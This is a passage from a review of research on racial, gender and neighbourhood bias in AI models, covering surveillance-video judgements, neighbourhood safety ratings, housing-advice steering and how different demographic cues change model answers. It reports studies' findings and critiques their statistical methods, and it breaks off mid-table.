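The length of a clip limits what a model can work out from it. In *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Surveillance?*, Yao, Danesh Pazho and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model, whether short surveillance clips contained abnormal behaviour. With their best prompt, it detected 36% of the abnormal one-second clips and 53% of the abnormal three-second clips in one collection of videos. A very short clip may not show why someone is at a door, so the person's appearance could influence the answer more. This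 is a guess, but it fits the finding of Guey and colleagues that demographic cues mattered most in unclear emergency calls.

### Describing what happened

A model can give fair answers to direct questions and still write biased descriptions. Fraser and Kiritchenko found an early example in *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024). They used an image generator to make near-identical pictures of Black and white men and women in the same scenes. Ten scenes could be read as innocent or criminal, such as a person opening a window who could be a homeowner or a burglar. They asked four early open models to choose between the two readings and found no significant difference by race.

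They then asked for descriptions and stories about the same pictures, and saw clear bias against Black men or Black women in three of the ten scenes. In two scenes, when the person was Black, one model mentioned a gun that was not in the picture. This part of the study was qualitative, and the bias was not always against Black people. For a picture of someone in a ski mask, one model described only the white man as a criminal.

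In *Identifying Ethical Biases in Action Recognition Models*, Băltărețu, Benschop and van Gemert (2026) ran a counterfactual audit on video. They simulated 200 short scenes of a person performing an action, rendered each with seven different skin textures, and ran them through three models that label actions from a fixed list. All three models changed some labels with skin tone, and the most accurate model changed the most. In one scene, a label changed from "cartwheeling" to "capoeira", an Afro-Brazilian martial art, when the skin became darker.

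Almost none of the differences between pairs of skin textures remained significant after a Bonferroni correction. But the researchers only tested whether some pairs caused more changes than others, so a model that changed its labels equally often for every pair would show no significant difference. They also made no comparison with an irrelevant change, such as a different shirt colour, so the experiment does not show whether the models respond to skin tone in particular or to almost any change in the picture.

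In the same study, the researchers placed each movement in an autumn park, a grey city square and a bright stadium. When the background was the park, the models tended towards a few labels, such as golf, whatever the person was doing. None of the backgrounds was a residential street, but the result makes it more plausible that the background influenced the models in the Ring study.

### Judging threat from a face

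In *FairLens*, Khazaie, Radwan and Raza (2026) ran the most direct recent test of threat judgements. They used 1,505 photographs of adults' faces, from a public collection labelled by race, sex and age, to ask eight vision-language models the same questions about hiring, law and health. Seven were open models, including versions of Llama, LLaVA and Qwen, and the eighth was OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

Nine of the multiple-choice questions concerned law and security. Several asked whether the person was likely to be a security threat, looked suspicious in a public place or seemed capable of violence. Others asked the model to choose between "police officer" and "suspect", or between "criminal" and "law-abiding civilian". Each question also offered "cannot tell", which was the correct answer to all but one, because a face is not evidence of any of these things. (The exception asked about objects that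 could be mistaken for a weapon, and the correct answer was "no".)

GPT-5.2 answered these nine questions correctly most often, 86% of the time, and Llama 3.2 Vision least often, 7% of the time. The average was 60%. Khazaie and colleagues then compared how often each group received an adverse answer, such as "suspect". The largest difference between any two groups, averaged over the eight models, was 2.1 percentage points for race, 1.8 for sex and 1.2 for age.

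These gaps are small, and some of them may be noise. The study has no confidence intervals or significance tests, as its authors acknowledge. The largest difference between groups can never be negative, so chance alone pushes it above zero, particularly with five racial groups, the smallest of which has 83 photographs. If every group had a true adverse rate of 10%, the measured rate for that smallest group would have a standard error of about 1 point. The published results do not show which groups received more adverse answers to the legal questions, so they cannot confirm or rule out the usual stereotype.

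Khazaie and colleagues warn that a small gap in percentage points can hide a large ratio. On the health questions, for example, one model gave adverse answers 0.1% of the time for Asian faces and 0.9% of the time for Black faces, a ninefold difference. But with 171 Asian faces and six questions, 0.1% is a single answer, and a second adverse answer would have roughly halved the ratio.

A model can have a small gap between groups and still be unsafe to use. A model that called everyone a suspect, for example, would have no gap. Similarly, when asked about a person's likely role or status, Llama 3.2 Vision made an unsupported guess 99% of the time, at nearly the same rate for every group.

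*Ask Me Again Differently* (2025) found a clearer pattern when it measured the probability that vision-language models gave to "yes" when asked whether a pictured person had various traits. The models tended to associate darker skin tones with negative traits and lighter ones with positive traits. Probabilities can reveal a tendency too weak to change the final answer, which may explain part of the contrast with *FairLens*. However, the test counted the traits on which a group scored above average, so a tiny difference weighed as much as a large one.

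Neither test provides much evidence about how models interpret doorbell camera footage. Cropped faces leave out posture, activity and place, which made up most of the information available to the models in the Ring study. *FairLens* also let models decline to judge, while Jain and colleagues asked for a yes or no. Gaps between groups might be larger if a product forced a choice.

### When to send an alert

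In some products, alerts depend on the written description of the footage. Ring's unusual-event alerts use its Video Descriptions technology, according to TechRadar's *Your Ring doorbell and cameras are getting a huge upgrade* (2026). Blink (2026), another Amazon camera brand, compares descriptions to decide which motion events belong together. A biased description could therefore affect which notifications a resident receives, even if the resident never reads it.

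Alerts about unusual events carry a further risk, because what is normal for a home depends on who usually visits. If the system took appearance into account, people who looked different from the usual visitors could trigger more alerts, even if the model contained no stereotypes.

*Evaluation of Vision-LLMs in Surveillance Video* (Benschop, Meo and colleagues, 2025) tested a system in which one model described a video and a second chose a label from the description alone, so it could not correct mistakes in the text. With four small open models as describers, the system was right about 82% to 86% of the time on videos that showed either a fight or normal activity, and its false-positive rate was between 8.5% and 24.5%. Blurring faces, which could remove a demographic cue, cut accuracy by 2 to 5 percentage points and raised the false-positive rate by 2 to 10.5 points. The researchers ran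 each experiment only once, so some of these changes may be noise.

False alarms varied far more in Cavasin, Tedeschi and colleagues' (2026) study of *VESSI*, a system meant to help investigators search long recordings. The system takes one frame per second and uses a model to judge whether it shows a particular crime, such as robbery or arson. The researchers checked 5,909 frames from 65 crime videos by hand. They also ran the system on 50 normal videos, testing each for all 13 types of crime.

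| Model | Frames showing the crime that it flagged | Other frames in crime videos that it flagged | Frames in normal videos that it flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 25% | 6% | 0.07% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 41% | 18% | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek-VL | 78% | 55% | 17% |
| InstructBLIP | 95% | 82% | 42% |

*Results for the four models in VESSI, averaged over three wordings of the question.*

The models that detected the most crime also raised the most false alarms. InstructBLIP detected nearly everything because it answered "yes" to nearly everything. At one frame per second, even Qwen2.5-VL's false alarm rate of 0.07% would produce two or three false alarms per hour for each type of crime. All four models are small, with about 7 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better.

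The wording of the question can matter as much as the choice of model. When Yao and colleagues defined abnormal behaviour only in general terms, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite caught 4% of the abnormal three-second clips and raised no false alarms. When they added a list of specific behaviours, such as fighting, the model caught 53%, but about one in five of its alarms was false. A company that sells such a system chooses the wording for its customers, so it could change how many innocent people are flagged without changing the model.

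Neither Benschop and colleagues nor Cavasin and colleagues report results by race, sex or neighbourhood. Any bias has more chances to do harm when false alarms are common, but readers cannot tell from an overall rate whether some groups are affected by more of the errors.

### What residents and police do with the output

Residents bring their own judgement and prejudices to the alerts they receive. Ring's *Video Descriptions, Single Event Alert (beta) and Unusual Event Alert (beta)* notes that when a customer shares a video, the description is shared with it, so a neighbour or police officer might read a model's account before watching the footage. It seems to be an open question how much such an account changes what people see in the footage, and whether the effect depends on the race of the person in the video.

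The closest evidence on police work comes from body cameras. *From Weapons to Events* (Mustafa and Husain, 2026) tested four systems on 27 published recordings from UK police forces, 118 minutes in total. Each system had to list events, such as an arrest or the use of a Taser, and transcribe the speech, attributing each utterance to an officer, a member of the public or someone else.

In the best system, which the researchers built themselves, 13.6% of reported events lacked support in the footage, and 27.7% of utterances were attributed to the wrong speaker. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did almost as well, at 14.2% and 30.8%. The weakest system, built on Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, had error rates of 29.5% and 47.6%.

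An automated judge decided whether the footage supported each event, and it counted partly supported, uncertain and duplicate events as unsupported, so not every unsupported event was an invention. When people checked a sample of 100 events, they put 25 in this broad category and found 15 of those clearly unsupported. The recordings were also harder than routine footage, since news outlets had published 24 of the 27 and many showed severe incidents. Such errors could still be serious in a police record, where a suspect might appear to have made a threat that somebody else shouted.

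The benchmark does not measure fairness. Mustafa and Husain chose not to label anyone's race, ethnicity, gender or age, because inferring these from footage raises its own concerns, and they note that their study is not evidence that disparities are absent. The transcripts could introduce disparities, because earlier research that they cite found that speech recognition makes more errors for some groups of speakers than for others. Dialect could therefore act as a demographic cue even in a system that ignored the picture.

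Police already use AI to process body-camera audio, including to draft officers' reports. Mustafa and Husain cite a randomised trial in which a report-drafting tool did not change how long reports took to complete. They also describe a system for reviewing body-camera audio that two US police departments used routinely without anyone assessing its accuracy. They argue that staff should check every AI-generated statement against the footage before it enters a record. This would catch some errors but take up some of the time these tools are meant to save.

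## How a neighbourhood's name changes a model's judgement of it

The models in the Ring study had only pictures, but people who ask a chatbot whether an area is safe, or where to look for a flat, usually name the area. Nguyen and Lin (2026), in *Is Your Neighborhood Safe?*, measured how much the name matters by asking seven models to rate the safety of walking alone at night in 77 neighbourhoods of Chicago and 109 of Los Angeles, and comparing the ratings with crime records and census data.

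The idea comes from sociological research on neighbourhood stigma, the bad reputation an area can get because of who lives there. Nguyen and Lin cite a 2001 study by Lincoln Quillian and Devah Pager, who found that people in Chicago, Seattle and Baltimore perceived more crime in neighbourhoods with more young Black men, even after adjustment for actual crime. In 2004, Robert Sampson and Stephen Raudenbush found that perceived disorder in about 500 small areas of Chicago rose with the share of minority and poor residents, regardless of how much disorder independent observation had recorded. More recently, Ariela Schachter and colleagues found that online rental listings mention the neighbourhood's name less often in areas with more Black residents. Language models learn from text written by people with these perceptions, so they could plausibly acquire the same associations.

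### Three ways to identify a place

Nguyen and Lin asked "How safe is it to walk alone at night in" a given place, and requested a whole number from 1 (extremely dangerous) to 10 (extremely safe). They identified each place by its coordinates, its name, or both, and always gave the city. The name effect is the rating with the name minus the rating with only the coordinates. Adding coordinates to the name made little difference, so the main results use the name alone.

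The researchers did not rely on the number a model printed. They used the expected rating, which weights each possible answer k by the probability p(k) that the model gave it:

expected rating = Σ k × p(k) / Σ p(k), for k from 1 to 10

A model that gives a 60% probability to 6 and 40% to 4 will usually print 6, but its expected rating is 5.2. The expected rating can be calculated only for models whose probabilities are available, which limited the choice of models. Six of the seven date from 2024: two small Llama models from Meta, two Qwen2.5 models from Alibaba, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. The seventh, DeepSeek V4, came out in 2026.

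Most models' ratings hardly varied between neighbourhoods when the models were given only coordinates. In Chicago, the standard deviation of the ratings across neighbourhoods was between 0.01 and 0.13 points for six of the seven models. With names, it rose to between 0.20 and 1.67 points.

GPT-4o was the exception. When it was given coordinates, its ratings had a spread of 0.67 points in Chicago, compared with 1.49 with names, and 0.91 in Los Angeles, compared with 1.41. GPT-4o-mini's spread with coordinates also reached 0.40 in Los Angeles. Nguyen and Lin conclude that larger models do act on coordinates, but DeepSeek V4, the newest model in the set, had a spread of only 0.12 in Chicago, so size cannot fully explain the difference.

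When given neighbourhoods' names, the models tended to give lower ratings to those with more violent crime. The rank correlation between a model's ratings and the violent-crime rate ranged from −0.38 to −0.80 across the seven models in Chicago, and from −0.12 to −0.73 in Los Angeles, where only the smaller Qwen model's correlation could easily have been due to chance.

For every model in both cities, the name also lowered ratings more in neighbourhoods with a larger share of the city's dominant marginalised group. Nguyen and Lin took this group to be Black residents in Chicago and Hispanic residents in Los Angeles. This pattern alone is not evidence of bias, because a model that responded only to crime would produce it wherever crime and demographic share rise together.

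### Separating crime from demographics

To separate the two, Nguyen and Lin fitted a regression for each model and city:

expected rating = a + b₁ × crime rate + b₂ × demographic share + b₃ × log income

Each factor is measured in standard deviations. If b₂ is negative and two neighbourhoods have the same recorded crime and income, the model gives a lower rating to the one with more Black or Hispanic residents.

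They also compared matched pairs of neighbourhoods. In Los Angeles, each pair had one neighbourhood that was at least 50% Hispanic and one that was at most 25% Hispanic. They matched the neighbourhoods so that the total difference in violent crime across pairs was as small as possible, and discarded any pair whose crime rates differed by more than half a standard deviation, which left 28 pairs.

| Model | Chicago: effect of the Black share | Los Angeles: effect of the Hispanic share | Los Angeles: gap in matched pairs |
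|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | +0.06 (−0.01 to +0.13) | −0.06 (−0.11 to −0.01) | −0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.03 (−0.12 to +0.23) | −0.29 (−0.40 to −0.18) | −0.76 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.00 (−0.17 to +0.23) | −0.19 (−0.35 to −0.03) | −0.31 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | +0.27 (−0.06 to +0.69) | −0.62 (−0.87 to −0.37) | −1.24 |
| GPT-4o-mini | +0.14 (−0.10 to +0.43) | −0.44 (−0.60 to −0.25) | −1.19 |
| GPT-4o | −0.33 (−0.54 to −0.07) | −0.49 (−0.67 to −0.31) | −1.87 |
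| DeepSeek V4 | +0.13 (−0.20 to +0.50) | −0.52 (−0.74 to −0.30) | −2.30 |

*Effects are in rating points per standard deviation of the group's share, with crime and income held constant and 95% intervals in brackets. The last column is the average rating of the more Hispanic neighbourhood minus that of its partner.*

In Los Angeles, all seven models rated neighbourhoods with a larger Hispanic share lower than their crime and income would predict. Nguyen and Lin illustrate the effect with two neighbourhoods that have the same crime rate and income, one 11% Hispanic and the other 78%. GPT-4o-mini would rate the second 1.14 points lower, about the same as the difference crime alone makes between its ratings of the city's safest and most dangerous neighbourhoods. The gap is 1.35 points for DeepSeek V4, 1.62 for the larger Qwen model and less than 0.2 for the smallest Llama model.

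The comparison of matched pairs shows the same pattern, and it does not depend on ratings falling linearly as crime rises. With only coordinates, the gap within pairs was close to zero for six models, but GPT-4o still rated the more Hispanic neighbourhoods 0.34 points lower. However, the researchers did not match the pairs on income, which differs greatly between the two groups. This probably partly explains why DeepSeek V4's gap of 2.30 points is much larger than its regression would suggest.

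This test is harder to run in Chicago because the percentage of Black residents and the violent-crime rate there have a correlation of 0.75. The Black share therefore predicts about 56% of the variation in crime, and only the rest can help distinguish a response to crime from a response to race. Nguyen and Lin found only eight acceptable matched pairs there, and no model had a significant gap. In the regression, GPT-4o was the only one of the seven models with a significant effect.

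Nguyen and Lin attribute the Chicago result to the city's limits as a test and don't count it as evidence against a penalty. That seems slightly too generous to their hypothesis, because a correlation of 0.75 widens the intervals, by about half if income is ignored, but still leaves them informative. For six of the seven models, the Chicago interval excludes an effect as large as the estimate for Los Angeles. The comparison is rough, since the two cities involve different groups and spreads, and a poor fit to the relationship between ratings and crime could hide an effect. Even so, only the GPT-4o results are good evidence that a model penalised Black neighbourhoods in Chicago beyond what recorded crime would predict.

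### Is it really the name?

A famous neighbourhood might get a different rating because the model's training text mentions it more often. Nguyen and Lin checked this by adding two measures of fame to their regressions: the number of views of each neighbourhood's Wikipedia page and how often its name appears in Dolma, a large public collection of training text. Neither measure weakened the demographic effect in any model. They also tried ten versions of the prompt, including different scales and questions about renting or a child walking alone. The main name effect never reversed direction, though the smallest Llama model gave every neighbourhood the same rating in four versions.

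In another experiment, Nguyen and Lin told GPT-4o-mini that each neighbourhood was in the other city, as in "the Englewood neighborhood of Los Angeles". Englewood is a high-crime, mostly Black area of Chicago. The rankings barely changed, with a correlation of 0.89 between the neighbourhoods' ratings under the real and false cities. They conclude that the model responds to the name rather than the place. However, it may have recognised Englewood and treated the wrong city as a mistake, as a person might.

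They also put each neighbourhood's true crime ranking into the prompt. If GPT-4o-mini had been using demographics only as a substitute for missing crime data, the demographic pattern should have disappeared. In Chicago, the correlation between the name effect and the Black share weakened from −0.50 to −0.33. In Los Angeles, the correlation with the Hispanic share strengthened from −0.59 to −0.68.

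At least in Los Angeles, a neighbourhood's name gives a model accurate information about crime but also leads it to penalise the neighbourhood unfairly for its demographics. Hiding the name would remove most of the information and most of the penalty.

### Do the crime figures measure danger?

A common objection to comparisons with crime records is that the records partly reflect where police choose to patrol. If officers record more offences in minority neighbourhoods, adjusting for recorded crime could hide some of the bias that the researchers want to measure.

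Nguyen and Lin tested whether the models' caution tracks violence or policing. They sorted Chicago's crimes by how much the recorded number of each type depends on police activity. Homicide depends on it least, because nearly every case is discovered, while drug offences, trespassing and prostitution depend on it most, because officers usually have to go looking for them. If the models were repeating patterns of enforcement, they should give lower ratings to neighbourhoods with more of these discretionary offences than to others with the same homicide rate.

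In Chicago, all seven models gave lower ratings to neighbourhoods with more homicide, with partial correlations from −0.18 to −0.74, while discretionary offences had no consistent relationship with ratings. But the homicide and discretionary offence rates have a correlation of 0.89 there, so it is hard to tell which one matters. The result was clearer in Los Angeles, where the correlation is only 0.18. Ratings again fell with homicide in every model, and they rose slightly with discretionary offences. However, the Los Angeles police data leave out drug and vice offences, so the discretionary category consists largely of trespassing.

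The test makes it less likely that the models merely reproduce patrol patterns, but it does not establish how large the demographic penalty is relative to the real danger. Homicide in Chicago is strongly correlated with the Black share of the population (0.77), so a model that responded to race would also appear to follow homicide. The main Los Angeles estimates adjust for all recorded violent crime, which misses crimes that residents do not report. If people in heavily Hispanic neighbourhoods are less likely to report crimes, for example because they fear immigration checks, the true risk would be higher than recorded and part of the penalty would be justified.

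The violent-crime rate is also a rough measure of the risk of walking at night. It covers all hours and includes violence between partners, much of which happens indoors. It counts crimes per resident, which overstates the danger in places with many visitors. If the less Hispanic neighbourhoods in the pairs included more nightlife and tourist areas, a walker there would be safer than the figures imply, and the models' higher ratings would be partly justified. These problems probably cannot explain a gap of one or two points, but they make its exact size uncertain.

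### Models that know a city better

The demographic pattern was generally stronger in models that knew more about the city. Nguyen and Lin tested this knowledge by asking models which part of the city a neighbourhood was in and by measuring how well they distinguished real neighbourhoods from invented ones such as "Ferncroft Heights". In Los Angeles, models that did better on the location test had a stronger link between the name effect and the Hispanic share (a rank correlation of −0.94 across the seven models). The other three correlations, between −0.47 and −0.75, were in the same direction but not statistically significant.

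Some of this is almost inevitable, because a model that barely recognises a name will give nearly the same rating everywhere or vary it for no clear reason, so its ratings cannot follow demographics or crime closely. The relationship is looser when measured in points. GPT-4o was the best at recognising real names in Los Angeles, but the larger Qwen model had the biggest demographic penalty in the regression. Seven models are also very few for a claim about scale. Still, the results give no reason to expect the penalty to disappear as models learn more about cities, because they seem to learn neighbourhoods' reputations along with the facts.

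For *The silicon gaze*, Kerche, Zook and Graham put 20.3 million queries to ChatGPT about countries, states, cities and neighbourhoods. They found that its answers reproduce long-standing inequalities between places, which they attribute to the uneven amount and quality of what people have written about each place. They also argue that such bias is intrinsic to generative AI, but a survey of a model's answers can't establish that.

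### Judging a street from a picture

A model can also judge a place's safety without being given its name. In *Multimodal Large Language Models Predict Urban Safety Perception*, Beneduce, Lepri and Luca (2025) showed four vision-language models street-view photographs from 56 cities and asked whether each scene was safe or unsafe. They took the correct answers from Place Pulse 2.0, a collection of street scenes that volunteers had rated online.

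This experiment varied the persona given to the model, not the residents of the street. The researchers told the model to answer as a person of a particular sex, age or race, and kept the photograph the same. In all four models, including GPT-5.1, female personas called more scenes unsafe than male personas did. The answers of Black and Native American personas often differed most from those the models gave with no persona. These default answers were closest to the male persona's, and usually to the middle-aged persona's.

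Such shifts are not necessarily errors, since surveys also find that women and men feel safe in different places. They are a problem if a city planner assumes the default answer represents everyone. But they do not show whether a model would judge a street more dangerous because Black or Hispanic people live there.

The answers without a persona are more relevant to the Ring videos, because they suggest that models draw on how a street looks. Across cities, the share of scenes that a model called unsafe correlated with the volunteers' share at 0.60 to 0.71. The models justified "safe" with words about greenery and good maintenance, and "unsafe" with words about decay and poor lighting. They called only 5.5% to 24.9% of scenes unsafe, while the volunteers called 51% unsafe. The volunteers came mostly from richer countries, so their judgements may reflect how outsiders see poorer cities.

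### Steering in housing advice

A model that associates places with groups can do more direct harm when someone asks it where to live. The US Fair Housing Act prohibits steering, which means guiding home-seekers towards or away from an area because of their race or another protected characteristic. Models have the information needed for steering. Inman's *Will chatbots make housing discrimination worse* (2023) describes a test in which ChatGPT readily named areas associated with white, Jewish, Asian and other communities in several American cities.

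Liu, So and colleagues (2024) ran the first large audit, *Racial Steering by Large Language Models*. They sent GPT-4 168,000 prompts about renting and buying in the ten largest US cities where minorities form a majority, and varied the user's race, sexuality, gender, family status and source of income. The Star's *AI can perpetuate racist bias in real estate, study finds* (2024) quotes one prompt from an earlier version of the study, in which a Black woman with a family asks where to buy a house in New York. GPT-4 tended to direct Black users to disadvantaged, mostly Black neighbourhoods. The final study also found "default whiteness", meaning that users who stated no race got recommendations most like those for white users.

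Liu and colleagues scored neighbourhoods on an opportunity index, which combines seven census measures such as income, poverty and unemployment. A high median rent raises the score, so a lower-scoring neighbourhood is not always a worse recommendation for someone with little money. Some Black users who mention their race may want to live in a Black neighbourhood, but the user in the quoted prompt doesn't ask for one. If a model answers as though they want one, it narrows their options without explaining why.

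Two later studies extended the audit to other models. In one, *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025), models chose from a list of 20 neighbourhoods for a Black or a white user. Larger models tended to show a bigger gap in opportunity than smaller models from the same family, similar to the pattern Nguyen and Lin found with safety ratings.

In *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment*, Samad, Lam and colleagues (2026) asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to recommend ZIP codes in Chicago, Houston, Los Angeles and New York. The user was Black, Hispanic, white or of unstated race. For each group, the researchers correlated how often a model recommended a ZIP code with the share of its residents who belonged to that group.

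Some models steered users by race when race was the only information given, and more models usually did so when the user also described a lifestyle. In Chicago, for example, when users described the same family needs, GPT-4o and Claude sent Black users mainly to majority-Black ZIP codes on the South Side and other users mainly to the North Side, where opportunity scores were higher. Preferences about budget and commuting produced little steering outside Houston, possibly because they leave less room for interpretation than a wish for "safety" or "community".

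The pattern varied by city. In Houston, once users described their preferences, models no longer steered Black users towards Black areas, and in some cases steered them away. Samad and colleagues conclude that results from one city don't generalise to others. They may be right, but some of the variation could be noise. For Black users who stated no preference, typically only one of the seven models steered in each city other than Los Angeles. Even if no model steered, seven independent tests would produce at least one significant result about 30% of the time.

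The most recent audit found that a renter's name or housing voucher made almost no difference to the flats recommended. Lo (2026), in *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum*, gave lists of 120 real New York rental listings to two versions of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, and asked for the best five for a renter with a stated budget, size and commute. The request came with no name, a white-sounding name, a Black-sounding name, or a mention of a housing voucher. Of 48 planned comparisons between these requests, 47 showed no significant difference after a multiplicity correction. In the other, mentioning a voucher led Claude to recommend slightly cheaper flats, which favoured the user. A further 105 comparisons of the census tracts where the recommended flats stood also showed no significant difference.

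The models made larger mistakes that affected everyone. In 39% of recommendations, the list contained a cheaper flat than the one recommended, with a shorter commute and at least as many bedrooms.

This result is compatible with the earlier ones, because Lo used newer models, signalled race through names instead of stating it, and gave the models rents and commuting times to compare. Any of these differences could explain the absence of steering. The listings also came from roughly the most expensive eighth of the market, with too many in Manhattan and too few in the Bronx and Queens, so the models had less opportunity to recommend a poor area to anyone. An audit that stated the renter's race and asked current models for open-ended advice would help to explain why the results differ.

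### Descriptions and prices

The neighbourhood could also affect how a model describes or values a home. In an early test of property advertisements, the National Fair Housing Alliance (2025) had models write descriptions for 800 listings in ZIP codes with different racial majorities. The tone was highly positive and hardly differed between areas. This is only mildly reassuring, because property advertisements are nearly always positive and a measure of tone would miss differences in which features receive praise.

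The evidence on house prices suggests that models narrow the gap between neighbourhoods. In *Generative AI and Price Discrimination in the Housing Market*, Tanlamai, Khern-am-nuai and Cohen compared the prices of 284,749 US homes with GPT-4o's estimates. They gave the model each home's ZIP code and details such as size, age and school ratings, and told it to use its knowledge of the area's demographics. Human-set prices were lower in areas without a white majority than for similar homes elsewhere, and GPT-4o's estimates reduced the difference. GERAD's *AI Reduces Price Gaps in Real Estate* gives the reduction as 8.7%. Figures for part of the sample in the study's *Online Appendix* imply a larger reduction, from about 20% of the price to 13%. The 8.7% may instead be how much GPT-4o raised prices in minority areas relative to white ones.

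GPT-4o's gap may be smaller because the model has only rough information about local prices, rather than because it is fairer. A model with such limited information would pull all its estimates towards the average, which would shrink any gap between areas, including a justified one. Conventional programs trained on the sale data reproduced more of the human gap and usually fitted prices more closely, which is consistent with this explanation.

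Lending by neighbourhood has received less attention. For instance, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (Bowen, Price and colleagues, 2025) varied the applicant's race but not the location of the home.

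## How names, dialect, stated identity and past conversation signal a group to a model

Liu and colleagues found racial steering in housing advice and Lo found almost none, perhaps partly because a stated race and a name reach a model in different ways. A stated identity names the group outright. A name only hints at it, and hints at age and social class as well. Dialect leaves the group unmentioned but changes the words of the request. A past conversation, which a chatbot may keep in memory, puts a hundred or more words about something else in front of the question, and people from different groups tend to bring up different things. (A neighbourhood's name is a cue too, as the safety ratings for Chicago and Los Angeles showed.)

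Most audits signal a group with one kind of cue and treat the result as the model's bias towards that group. Tonneau and colleagues tested this assumption by asking the same models the same questions with four kinds of cue.

### Four cues for the same questions

The researchers took 501 questions from Kearney and colleagues' earlier study of advice. They varied the wording, jobs and cities to produce 4,440 health questions, 5,000 salary questions and 5,000 legal questions. Each asked for a yes or no, or a single figure in dollars. They then added cues for Black and White users and for men and women, which brought the total to 14.8 million prompts.

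The names came from three published lists, with 50 names from each list for every combination of race and sex. Names and stated identities appeared as a line of stored memory, such as "User is a Black male". For dialect, GPT-5 nano translated the questions into African American English, so that "I have had unexplained weight loss" became "I done had unexplained weight loss". A native speaker checked all 546 phrases used to build the translated questions and corrected two. The past conversations were real exchanges between chatbots and people in the United States who were hired through data-labelling platforms and had given their race and sex, including one that began with a question about converting a Cadillac Escalade to electric power.

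The models that answered were two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which had its reasoning turned off to save money.

### Comparing the shifts

To compare cues, Tonneau and colleagues first measured how far each one moved the answer to each question:

shift on question i = average answer with the cue − answer without any cue

They then correlated the shifts across questions. A correlation of 1 means that two cues shift answers in the same pattern across questions, and a correlation of 0 means that the patterns are unrelated.

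The three name lists share few names, but they correlated at about 0.99 for both Black and White cues. The two collections of past conversations correlated at 0.92, and names correlated with stated identities at 0.84. Past conversations had an average correlation of about 0.7 with other kinds of cue. Dialect, which the researchers tested only for Black users, had an average of just 0.49.

They also found that the kind of cue affected the pattern of changes in a model's answers more than the group did. These patterns had an average correlation of 0.98 between the Black and White versions of one kind of cue, but only 0.66 between different kinds of cue for the same group. Telling a model that the user is called Tyrone therefore changes its answers in nearly the same pattern as telling it that the user is called Greg, while rewriting the question in African American English produces quite a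 different pattern.

This does not mean that the models treated Black and White users equally, because a constant difference between the groups does not affect a correlation. Suppose Black names change three salary recommendations by −$1,000, −$3,000 and −$5,000, and White names change the same three by $0, −$2,000 and −$4,000. The correlation is 1, yet the recommendation for the Black user is $1,000 lower each time. The correlation would also be 1 if one group's shifts were all twice as large as the other's.

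Another reason to expect high correlations is that each question had only one version without a cue, and the researchers subtracted its answer from both the Black and the White averages. If that answer was unusually high, both shifts would be low. Suppose that names had no effect and the answers varied only by chance. Each list supplied 100 names per race, so the averages would contain little noise, and almost all the variation in the shifts would come from the shared baseline. The two sets of shifts would then have a correlation of 1/(1 + 1/100), or about 0.99. The near-perfect agreement between name lists, and between Black and White names, is therefore weak evidence that names had any consistent effect.

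The lower correlations are more informative. Each collection of conversations also had 100 per race, so noise alone would lower its correlation with names only to about 0.99, and the measured correlation was far lower. Dialect had only one version of each question, so noise alone would lower its correlation with names to about 0.7. The measured average was 0.49, so dialect does seem to affect different answers than the other cues do, but the difference is probably smaller than that figure suggests.

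### When the direction of bias depends on the cue

Comparing the group gap across cues shows more directly whether the choice of cue matters. Tonneau and colleagues divided the average outcome for Black users by the average for White users, so a ratio of 1 means parity. For GPT-5.2's legal advice, the ratio ranged from 0.959 with one cue to 1.024 with another. An auditor who used only one of these cues could conclude that the model was either less or more likely to tell Black users that the law was on their side, depending on the cue.

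Both gaps are small. In a smaller rerun, GPT-5.2 answered "yes" to between 27% and 38% of the legal questions, depending on the cue. If one in three answers is "yes", the two ratios amount to gaps of about 1.4 percentage points against Black users and 0.8 points in their favour.

The three subjects and three models make nine combinations. In eight of the nine, both for race and for sex, at least two cues gave ratios that were on opposite sides of parity and differed significantly from each other, though one of the two might not differ significantly from parity. However, every ratio for race was within about 8% of parity, and the sign of a gap changes easily when the gap is close to zero. With so many prompts, even a trivial difference between two cues can be statistically significant. For example, one of the eight reversals for race was in GPT-5.2's salary advice, where the lowest ratio was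 0.999, a difference of less than $100 in the recommended salary.

A single cue disagreed with the majority of cues for the same model and subject in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for sex. The researchers conclude that an audit with one cue would get the direction of the gap wrong a quarter to a third of the time. This is an overstatement, because their count includes cases where one cue showed a gap and the majority showed none, or the reverse.

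Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, using about 10.5 million responses from seven models. They used names, stated identities and past conversations in two versions each, and tested for differences by age, gender and race on eight tasks, for a total of 24 tests per cue. Names in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message) produced a significant difference in one test. Identities that users stated in their own messages produced significant differences in 20. Real past conversations did so in nine, and another cue led to exactly the same conclusion in only two of those nine.

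On two of the tasks, judging who was at fault in a personal dispute and writing about political issues, stating the user's race also produced a difference between Black and White users in the opposite direction to the one that past conversations often produced.

The answers in this study had correlations of 0.91 to 0.96 across cues. These are higher than most of the figures from Tonneau and colleagues because they compare the answers themselves, not just the shifts, and answers agree whenever a question has an easy answer. The significance tests are less reliable because they treated every response as a separate observation, even though each group had only five names and five conversations of each type. A difference between groups could come from one unusual conversation.

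Weeber and colleagues suggest that a model treats an identity stated by the user as a request for a tailored answer. This seems plausible because people seldom mention their race when asking about a salary unless they think it matters. Audits that rely on stated identities may therefore exaggerate how differently a model treats ordinary users. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect when models play a person instead of advising one. They had five open models describe themselves as members of 15 groups. The descriptions were less stereotyped when a name such as "Ms. Hernandez" signalled the group than when the prompt said "a Hispanic woman".

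### How strongly a cue signals the group

Tonneau and colleagues tested two explanations for the differences between cues. The first is that some cues barely signal the group. To test this, they showed each model the same prompts again and asked it to classify the user as Black, White or unknown.

| Cue for a Black user | Llama 3.1 | OLMo 2 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
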